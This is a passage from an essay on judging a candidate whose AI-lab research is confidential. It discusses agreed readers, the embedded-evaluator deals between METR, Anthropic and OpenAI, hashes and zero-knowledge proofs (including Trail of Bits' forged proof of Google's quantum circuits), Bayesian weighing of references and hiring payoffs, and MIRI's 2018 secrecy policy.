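Two days of the reader's time at $1,000 a day would cost $2,000. The lawyers on both sides would probably cost more, and the whole process could take weeks. It is therefore worth trying with a finalist for a senior post, but not with everyone on a shortlist.

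### Why a lab might agree or refuse

A lab might agree because the arrangement would help it recruit. Some researchers fear that a ban on publishing will ruin their careers, and a lab could reassure them by promising that anyone who leaves may have one piece of work assessed. The lab would keep a good deal of control, since the study would stay on its computers and it could remove secrets from the verdict. A lab that wants competent regulators also has some interest in helping them find good staff.

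The lab has several reasons to refuse to let an outsider read the study. If 100 researchers leave each year and each request takes two days of staff time, the lab would spend 200 working days a year helping former employees, some of whom are joining competitors. Its lawyers may also worry that showing the study to an outsider would weaken its protection as a trade secret. A confidentiality agreement with the reader normally prevents that, but a cautious lawyer may still refuse.

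Outsiders who hold a lab's secrets can also attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and in May probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A single academic reader would have far weaker defences, which is a strong reason to read the study at the lab and take no copy home.

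The lab may also refuse because the study is embarrassing, but give one of the other reasons instead. The institute can therefore learn almost nothing from a refusal about whether the study is good. Many labs will probably refuse or never reply. The institute should set a deadline of about three weeks, so that the appointment does not depend on the lab's lawyers. If the lab won't admit a reader, it may still approve the memo.

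### Outside groups inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Labs sometimes let outsiders read confidential material. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outside experts examine the evidence and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can require some redactions but can't veto a report.

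METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how such redactions work in practice. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and took no payment, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions existed and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

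These rights made a difference in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers who know that METR was free to disagree publicly have more reason to believe it when it agrees.

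A month later, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes as essential to the deal its right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant further requests for access, and forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

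The table compares two of these arrangements with a more traditional one from June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA.

| | METR and OpenAI, June 2026 | METR and Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Transluce and OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, its raw reasoning and written answers to questions | Internal data and interviews with staff | Selected models, internal tests and records, for six weeks |
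| Company's control over the report | Legal and communications staff had to approve it | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| What the group may say about the limits | It disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether that affected the findings | Which requests OpenAI refused and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

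MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that OpenAI had not kept its promise.

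Other critics doubt that even generous access is enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and says that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Almost anyone qualified to read Karin's study could have similar ties, so her reader should state his in the verdict. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* to relying on expert judgement that nobody else can inspect, because companies and regulators can't build safety standards on it. Her objection is weaker when an institute is filling one post, because it needs only a good decision about Karin, not a rule for the whole industry.

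These groups all examine models and company practices, not individual researchers. A METR report may confirm that a lab's tests for deception are sound, but it will not show whether Karin designed them. The institute can still copy their terms. The most useful is the reviewer's right to say whether a redaction affected his conclusions. A lab that has already granted this right to METR or Transluce will find it harder to call the same request unreasonable.

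### Proving that a file existed by a certain date

Cryptography can prove a few things about a secret file without anyone having to trust an agreed reader. The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to make a second file with the same hash.

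Suppose that on 2 March 2026, with the lab's permission, Karin had calculated the hash of her finished study and posted it on a public site that records dates. Readers would have learned nothing about the study. If the lab released it in 2028, anyone could calculate its hash and compare that with the posted one. If they matched, the study must have existed, word for word, by 2 March 2026.

The date comes from the site, not the hash, so a hash on a personal web page that Karin could edit later would prove little. A hash can also leak information if the file is very short. If she hashed only a test score between 0.0 and 100.0, an outsider could calculate the hashes of all 1,001 possible scores and see which one matched. She could prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. Someone could also publish hashes of ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only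 the one that came true, so a correct prediction is less impressive if its owner has published many hashes.

A hash proves nothing until somebody sees the file, so it would be most useful in combination with the agreed reader. He could calculate the hash of the document the lab gave him and check it against the one from March. A match would show that no colleague had improved the study since then and that the lab had not removed an embarrassing chapter. It would not show that the study is good or that Karin wrote it.

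Karin left in June 2026 and should not have a copy of the study, so she can't do any of this now. Researchers who still work at a lab could ask for permission before they leave. The lab would reveal very little by agreeing, although a hash with a title or name attached shows that the document exists.

### Google's hidden quantum circuits

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret file has a certain property without revealing the file. Google tried this with a major research result in 2026, and the attempt shows what such proofs can do and how they can fail.

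On 31 March, Google's quantum-computing group announced a much more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported two circuits, which are lists of operations for a quantum computer to carry out. One needed at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. The other needed up to 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million Toffoli gates. The group estimated that either circuit could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates.

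The group did not publish the circuits. Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement about a year earlier, wanted to publish them, as he had done with similar work. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, recalls meeting "pushback on the wisdom of publishing", because the details might help attackers more than defenders if such computers arrived soon. But the group also worried that an unsupported claim could cause panic among cryptocurrency owners. It consulted the US government and settled on a zero-knowledge proof. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other research teams to use such proofs too.

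Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two numbers. Someone runs it on the secret numbers 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In Google's case, the secret input was a circuit and the program was a simulator that anyone could inspect. The simulator ran the circuit on 9,024 random problems, stopped if any answer was wrong, and counted the qubits and gates. The published proof therefore showed that Google had a circuit that passed every test and stayed within the stated limits. A circuit that failed on 1% of problems would have practically no chance of passing all 9,024. One that failed on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, and one that failed on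 0.01% would pass about 40% of the time. The attack can tolerate such rare errors.

The proof covered less than the announcement did. The simulator tested a single step, point addition, which the full attack repeats about 28 times. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits also depended on hardware assumptions that the simulator did not test.

#### The forged proof

Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, which appeared to beat both of Google's circuits on every measure. The proof relied on mistakes that company researcher Keegan Ryan had found in Google's simulator, not on a better circuit.

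The simulator recognised 18 kinds of operation, each with a number, but did not check that the numbers in a circuit were valid. With a carefully chosen invalid number, Ryan could make the simulator carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The simulator also let him use the same qubit as both the input and the output of an operation, which reset the qubit to zero. A real quantum computer can't erase information like this. Even with both tricks, he still needed to save 113 qubits to beat Google's smaller circuit, and he had to combine two known algorithms to do it.

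Google's original checking software accepted the result, and nobody examining the proof could have told it from a genuine breakthrough. Google corrected the program, and the mistakes did not affect its scientific claims. Ryan could find them only because Google had published the simulator with good documentation. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs move the need for trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. An institute that accepted such a proof from a candidate would need someone to examine the checking program, and finding that person could be harder than finding an expert to read a study.

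#### The reproduction

By early June the circuits were no longer much of a secret. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), by André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria, presents circuits that use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and about 11% fewer Toffoli gates. The table gives the costs of one point addition, using figures from Trail of Bits and those collected in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026).

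| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 reported, about 6 million in reality |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher had worked out the main idea from the Google group's earlier papers, one of which described a similar trick for a different problem. Gidney congratulated him and gave several reasons why such secrets will not last. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn whom to threaten. "We should just publish openly," he concluded. By September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) was describing an open project to improve the same kind of circuit.

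Gidney is probably right about dangerous research, where the secret has to last for years. But an evaluator needs the proof to hold only until it decides, and a later reproduction would confirm that the candidate's claim was realistic. The reproduction could also make her look less original, since someone else would have published first, but a hash would help with that. If Gidney had published a hash of his circuit in the summer of 2025, he could now release the file and prove that he had it almost a year before Schrottenloher's paper.

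### Which claims a proof can settle

Zero-knowledge proofs suit results that a computer can check. A researcher could in principle use one to show that she has a valid proof of a stated theorem, or a program that solves a type of problem within a certain number of steps. Few claims about safety research can be checked this way, as the table shows for Karin.

| Claim | Hash | Zero-knowledge proof | Agreed reader |
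|---|---|---|---|
| The study existed when she left in June 2026 | Yes, if she published one by then and someone can now see the file | Only if she published the proof by then | Yes, if the version history is reliable |
| The search tool beats a keyword search | No | Only on conversations that its maker had not seen | Yes, if he can run it |
| Her tests measured deception and not confusion | No | No | Yes, as a matter of judgement |
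| The weakness in the safety training was serious | No | No | Yes, as a matter of judgement |
| She did the work herself | No | No | Partly, from the records and a colleague |

The search tool seems the most promising of these. Suppose the institute published its 2,000 marked conversations and Karin's lab supplied a proof that the tool found 75 of the 100 deceptive ones. Because the tool is secret, it could be a list of the right answers, and the proof would still be valid. Google avoided this problem because a computer can invent new addition problems and calculate the answers. A computer can't do the same with conversations, because people have to read each one and decide whether the model was being deceptive.

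The proof also has to cover every step of the computation, which takes a lot of computing power even for a small program and would take far more for a tool that relies on a large AI model. It would be much easier for the institute to send the lab 2,000 new conversations, keep the marks to itself and ask for a list of the ones the tool flagged. This needs no cryptography and reveals little about how the tool works. But the institute would have to trust the lab to run the tool that Karin built rather than a later version.

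None of these methods can prove who did the work. A proof shows that whoever made it had the file, and a colleague who had copied the file could make the same proof. Google's paper had nine authors, and readers know that Gidney found the key improvement because he said so on his blog and none of the others contradicted him. Karin would also need the lab's permission to make any proof, because she would have to run its confidential file through the checking program.

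## Reaching a decision on incomplete evidence

The institute will probably have to decide about Karin without an expert opinion on her study, because her old lab may never answer the letter asking it to let an expert read it. The panel will have a short list of publications, some test results, two references and the name of a famous employer. In an open discussion, one memorable anecdote can easily outweigh all of these, but some simple arithmetic makes that less likely.

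### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing an estimate when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. If Karin has a 20% chance of being strong, there is one chance that she is for every four that she is not, so the odds are 1/4, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the candidate is strong as it is if she is not. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds that she is strong, 0.5 halves them, and 1 leaves them unchanged. The probability that she is strong is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

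A panel should define "strong" before it looks at the evidence. Here it means someone the institute would still be glad to have hired two years later. All the inputs below are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for AI researchers. A panel should replace them with its own.

### What a missing paper means

Karin has no first-author paper from her three years at the lab. Suppose that 70% of strong researchers and 30% of others would write a publishable first-author paper in that time. If the lab let everyone publish, 30% of strong researchers and 70% of others would have no first-author paper. The likelihood ratio for having no paper would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, and a prior estimate of 20% that Karin is strong would fall to about 10%.

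Now suppose the lab blocks 80% of papers, whoever wrote them. Only 14% of strong researchers and 6% of others would have a public paper, leaving 86% and 94% without one. The ratio is 0.86/0.94, or 0.91, so the probability that Karin is strong falls only from 20% to 19%. Her lack of a public paper is almost no evidence, because nearly everyone at the lab lacks one too.

A lab might also block more of its good papers, since those would help rivals most, or it might release only the papers that make it look impressive.

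| What the lab blocks (assumed) | Ratio for no paper | Ratio for a visible paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 2.33 |
| Half of all papers | 0.76 | 2.33 |
| 80% of all papers | 0.91 | 2.33 |
| 90% of strong researchers' papers, 60% of others' | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| 60% of strong researchers' papers, 90% of others' | 0.74 | 9.33 |

If the lab ignores quality when it blocks papers, a visible paper is as good a sign as it would be anywhere else. If the lab mainly blocks papers by its best people, a visible paper counts slightly against its author, since the lab evidently thought it could spare the result. Even then, having no paper barely helps Karin, because a ratio of 1.06 would raise her chance only from 20% to 21%. A candidate who hints at brilliant secret work should therefore get no credit for the hint.

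The panel can roughly tell which row applies by checking what Karin's colleagues published. If six of the eight people who worked on deception published as first authors in the same years, the lab can't have been blocking 80% of papers, and her gap counts against her. If none of them did, her gap means very little. The best comparison is with people of similar seniority, because senior staff may find it easier to get a paper approved.

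Her assignments also affect how strongly a lack of papers counts against her. If she mostly ran tests and built tools, perhaps only 20% of strong researchers and 10% of others would have written a paper in that job. The likelihood ratio for having no papers would then be 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, even at a lab that blocked no publications.

### Karin's case, step by step

Suppose Karin passes the institute's tests and gets a warm reference from her former manager and another from a teammate.

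| Evidence | Assumption | Ratio | Odds | Chance she is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One in five applicants with her background is strong | | 0.25 | 20% |
| No first-author paper | The lab blocks 80% of papers | 0.91 | 0.23 | 19% |
| Passes the tests | 70% of strong candidates pass, and 30% of others | 2.33 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Warm reference from her manager | 80% of strong candidates get one, and 50% of others | 1.6 | 0.85 | 46% |
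| Warm reference from a teammate | It mostly repeats the manager's | 1.1 | 0.94 | 48% |

The tests change the estimate most, but a ratio of 2.33 is generous for a single test. If strong people are the top fifth of applicants and 38% of applicants pass, a test with a validity coefficient of 0.4 gives a ratio of about 1.9. The final estimate for Karin would then be 43%. A ratio of 2.33 suits a work sample and a structured interview combined better.

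The ratio of 1.6 for the manager's reference is also slightly high. Pajo's average coefficients imply a ratio between 1.2 and 1.5 for an above-average reference. The higher figure is reasonable only because this manager compared Karin with about fifteen people and described a decision that she changed.

The starting point matters more than either of these. With the same evidence, a panel that began at 10% would finish at 29%, and one that began at 30% would finish at 62%. The panel should therefore agree on its starting figure before it opens Karin's file. Its own hiring record is a good guide. If four of the last twenty people it hired from companies proved strong, 20% is reasonable, though perhaps high, because the people it hired were probably better than the average applicant.

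### References that repeat each other

If the panel had treated the teammate's reference as independent, it would have multiplied by 1.6 again and reached 58%. It would then have wrongly preferred Karin to a rival candidate at 53%.

The second reference is worth less because the teammate probably formed his opinion partly by talking to the manager and watching the same projects. Suppose that when the manager gives a warm reference, the teammate also gives one for 96% of strong researchers and 87% of others. The teammate's warm reference then multiplies the odds that the candidate is strong by only 0.96/0.87, or about 1.1, because he would probably have agreed with the manager either way.

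The panel would learn much more if the teammate disagreed. On the same assumptions, a teammate is lukewarm about 4% of strong researchers and 13% of others, a ratio of 0.31. Karin's chance of being a strong researcher would fall from 46% to 21%. A panel should not let one lukewarm call decide the case, since the teammate may have quarrelled with her. But it has good reason to make its second call to someone outside the team, even if that person saw less of her work.

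Other evidence can overlap too. People who explain experiments well have an advantage in both work samples and interviews. If an agreed reader talks to one of Karin's colleagues at the lab and the panel also uses that colleague as a referee, the panel may count his opinion twice.

The reader's own judgement of the study would be largely new evidence. Suppose a reader would give a favourable verdict on 60% of strong researchers' best work and 20% of others'. A favourable verdict would then be three times as likely if Karin is a strong researcher as if not, and would raise the chance that Karin is one from 48% to 74%. An unfavourable verdict would be half as likely (40% against 80%) and would lower that chance to 32%. If the lab refuses to admit a reader, the estimate should stay at 48%.

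### What the lab's own decisions reveal

The lab's decision to hire Karin is relevant evidence, but the panel's 20% starting point already includes it. Suppose that 10% of all applicants for such posts are strong (odds of 0.111), and that strong applicants are 2.25 times as likely as others to have worked at a frontier lab. The odds that an applicant from a lab is strong are then 0.111 × 2.25 = 0.25, or a probability of 20%.

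The danger is that the panel counts the lab's name again later. A panel member may remark that her CV is impressive, score a hesitant answer kindly because she "must know this", or trust a referee more because he worked at the same famous company. If these judgements together multiply Karin's odds by 2.25 again, her probability rises from 48% to 68% though no one has learned anything new about her. The simplest protection is to have people who don't know where she worked score her written test. It also helps to remember that the lab probably hired her based on an interview and a coding test, which measure some of the same skills as the institute's own tests.

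A promotion could be more informative, because the people who decided on it could see her unpublished work. If the lab promotes half of its strong researchers within three years and a quarter of the others, a promotion has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the lack of one has a ratio of 0.67. However, her manager probably recommended the promotion, so if he is also her referee, the panel should give it little weight beyond his reference.

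Promotion also depends on what the lab wanted. A company that doubles its staff in a year needs many new managers and may promote people who are merely competent. A lab that cares most about its next product may pass over someone who spends six months finding a flaw in its safety training, though a public institute would want that person. The panel should ask what the candidate was promoted for before giving the promotion a ratio of 2.

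### Hire, trial or reject

Whether 48% is good enough depends on the value of a strong appointment, the harm done by a weak one, and the cost of finding out more. Suppose a strong hire is worth 10 units to the institute and a weak one costs it 4. A trial costs 1 unit and identifies people correctly 80% of the time, whether they are strong or weak. If p is the probability that the candidate is strong, the average results are:

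- Hire now: 10p − 4(1 − p), which equals 14p − 4.
- Run a trial and follow its result: 8p − 0.8(1 − p) − 1, which equals 8.8p − 1.8.
- Reject: 0.

The institute should reject a candidate when p is below about 20%, run a trial when it is between about 20% and 42%, and hire immediately when it is higher. At 48%, hiring Karin is worth 2.8 units on average and a trial 2.5, so the institute should hire her, though the margin is small.

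Whether a trial is the best choice depends heavily on its accuracy. If it identified people correctly only 70% of the time, it would be best only between about 27% and 31%. The evidence on trials is old and thin, so an institute should not run one just to avoid making a decision.

The same method can show whether the agreed reader is worth paying for. The institute would hire Karin if the reader's verdict was favourable and run a trial if it was not, which would raise its average result from about 2.8 units to 3.1. If one unit is $30,000, roughly the cost of a two-month trial, the verdict is worth about $10,000. The reader's fee would be $2,000, so the arrangement is worthwhile if the lawyers cost less than $8,000.

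These payoffs may understate the harm of a weak appointment in Karin's case, because she would lead a team, and a poor leader can waste other people's work and drive good researchers away. If a weak hire did 10 units of harm instead of 4, the institute should reject below 30%, run a trial from 30% to 70%, and hire above 70%. At 48%, Karin would get a trial, or an ordinary appointment with a probation period and the same written goals. If a favourable verdict from the reader raised that to 74%, the institute should appoint her directly.

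A foundation can often accept a lower probability. It might pay a $100,000 grant in two halves and treat the first six months as a trial, so that a weak grantee costs it $50,000. A regulator may need a higher probability, because a bad safety test could let a dangerous model through. If one post has several good candidates, the institute should use the thresholds only to decide who is worth considering, then compare those candidates with each other.

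Writing the payoffs down also helps to correct a bias towards rejecting candidates. A panel sees its bad appointments every day, but it rarely finds out when someone it rejected did excellent research elsewhere. Its members may therefore become too cautious without noticing, especially about candidates whose work is confidential.

### A few very productive researchers

The calculation so far treats all strong researchers as equally valuable, but a few often contribute far more than the rest. Suppose nine in ten strong hires are worth 10 units each and the tenth is worth 100. The average value of a strong hire then rises from 10 to 19 units. If a weak hire again loses the institute 4 units, it should now reject a candidate only when the probability that they are strong is below 11%, run a trial from 11% to 31%, and hire above 31%.

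Karin's starting figure of 20% would have justified a trial before the panel knew anything else about her. This is a good argument for giving more people a chance to show their work, especially when a trial takes little time or money. It also makes rejecting people for having few papers a more serious mistake, because one of them might be the person worth 100.

But almost any candidate whose work nobody can see might be a genius, so the argument is no reason to prefer Karin to someone else with the same chance of being strong. The panel would need specific evidence that she is exceptional, such as a referee who has managed many good researchers and ranks her first among them. An institute also gains from an exceptional researcher only if it gives her the freedom and computing power to do exceptional work, so at a small public body the best hires may be worth 20 units rather than 100.

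### How one donor treated MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, presented donors with a similar problem in November 2018, when it announced that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that an idea about safety might also help others build more powerful AI, and that this is hard to predict. Its researchers had also reported thinking more freely when they knew they would not have to share their ideas. MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders studying the same problems.

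Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the group's decision to go silent was useful if only because "it generates data for the community" about the consequences.

Partly as a result, MIRI lost a regular donor, who also wrote an annual guide to AI safety organisations for other donors. He had supported MIRI for many years and considered its work groundbreaking, but in December 2018 he decided that he could not give while it disclosed so little. He accepted that some research has to be secret, and he worried that refusing to fund it would tempt people to reveal dangerous findings for money. But MIRI might also have had nothing worth publishing, or might have been fooling itself about the importance of its secrets. He argued that paying everyone who claimed to be doing vital secret work would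 attract charlatans. He was also put off by MIRI's large budget and large reserves.

By the reasoning above, MIRI's silence after the announcement gave almost no evidence about its research, because MIRI would have kept quiet about good and bad results alike. The donor's argument about charlatans concerns how other people would behave if claims of secret work earned money, so it does not depend on what the silence revealed. It also applies to hiring. If the institute gave credit for work that nobody could check, candidates with nothing to show would soon start citing NDAs.

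Several people disagreed with him when he took the same position in 2019. One, whose research MIRI funded, thought it fair to judge an organisation only by its public work, but not to disqualify it for keeping other work secret. Another doubted that the policy had changed much, because few outsiders had checked MIRI's work even when it was open. This second critic recalled that a large foundation had thought poorly of MIRI's research until one paper impressed it enough to make a substantial grant. If he remembered correctly, one good result that outsiders could read helped MIRI more than years of work they could not follow. This supports asking a lab to release or show just one piece of a candidate's work.

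MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* reported "less concrete progress than we expected" on the research it had described in 2018, and said it was scaling the work back. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* also described limited progress on these projects, which had begun in 2017. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that the projects had "largely failed", in a passage that MIRI quoted in a summary for the LessWrong forum. In 2024, MIRI said it had spent the next several years reorienting and exploring other options. The donor wrote in 2021 that the 2020 news hardly changed his opinion, because he had never given MIRI much credit for the secret programme.

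His decision looks good in hindsight, but the outcome is weak evidence that he was right to distrust the secrecy. Most ambitious research fails, whether or not anyone publishes it, and MIRI admitted the failure itself. He also seems to have missed an early warning in 2019, when MIRI said that progress was slower than it expected. He gave this little weight because he thought such reports mainly reflected how keen an organisation was to sell itself. One of his readers replied that a charity appealing for money has little reason to invent bad news. The reader was right, and a panel should likewise give more weight to admissions of poor progress than to claims of success.

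Unlike MIRI, Karin did not choose to be silent. MIRI could have invited a few large donors to read its work in confidence and vouch for it, as the donor himself suggested, whereas Karin can only ask her old lab for permission. A grantmaker is in a stronger position when an applicant proposes to do secret work in future, because it can require the applicant to accept an agreed reader before it pays anything.

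### A one-page record

The panel should keep a short record for each finalist so that members can see where they disagree and the institute has something to check later. Each line states a claim, the evidence for it, what the source stands to gain, and the panel's confidence. "High" means at least 90% sure, "medium" 60% to 90%, and "low" less than 60%. "Not assessed" means the panel has no useful evidence either way, so nobody should treat it as a low score.

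| Claim | Evidence | Source's interest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She worked on tests for deception | Two safety reports fit her dates; an outside testing group thanked her | The group needs the lab's goodwill but has little stake in her career | High |
| She found a fault in one test and persuaded the lab to replace it | Her former manager's account; a teammate agreed, but had discussed it with him | The manager may still own shares in the lab | Medium |
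| She built the search tool | She described it two months before the lab mentioned it; she built a good one for the work sample | She wants the post | Medium |
| Her unreleased study is good | None; the lab did not reply to the request for a reader | | Not assessed |
| She can design an experiment and defend it | Work sample and oral defence, with two independent scorers | One scorer knew where she had worked | High |
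| She can lead a small team | A former trainee's reference | The trainee may need a reference from her | Low |

Under the table, the panel adds its calculation and decision:

- **Starting estimate:** 20%, agreed before anyone read her file.
- **Likelihood ratios:** 0.91 for no first-author paper, 2.33 for the tests, 1.6 for the manager, 1.1 for the teammate.
- **Result:** 48%, or anywhere from 29% to 62% with a different starting estimate.
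- **Payoffs:** 10 for a strong hire, −10 for a weak one because she would lead a team, and −1 for a trial.
- **Decision:** appoint her with a six-month probation period and written goals.
- **What would have changed it:** a favourable verdict from an agreed reader, which would have justified appointing her without the extra checks.
- **Date to review the estimate:** two years after she starts.

The record should contain no secrets, and Karin should be able to see it and correct factual mistakes. The panel should not change the ratios even if it later changes its mind about her, because the review is useful only if it tests what people believed at the time. One appointment can't show whether 48% was a good estimate. But if the institute makes twenty appointments at around 50% and only four turn out to be strong, its panels have been too generous and should lower their starting estimates or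 their ratios.
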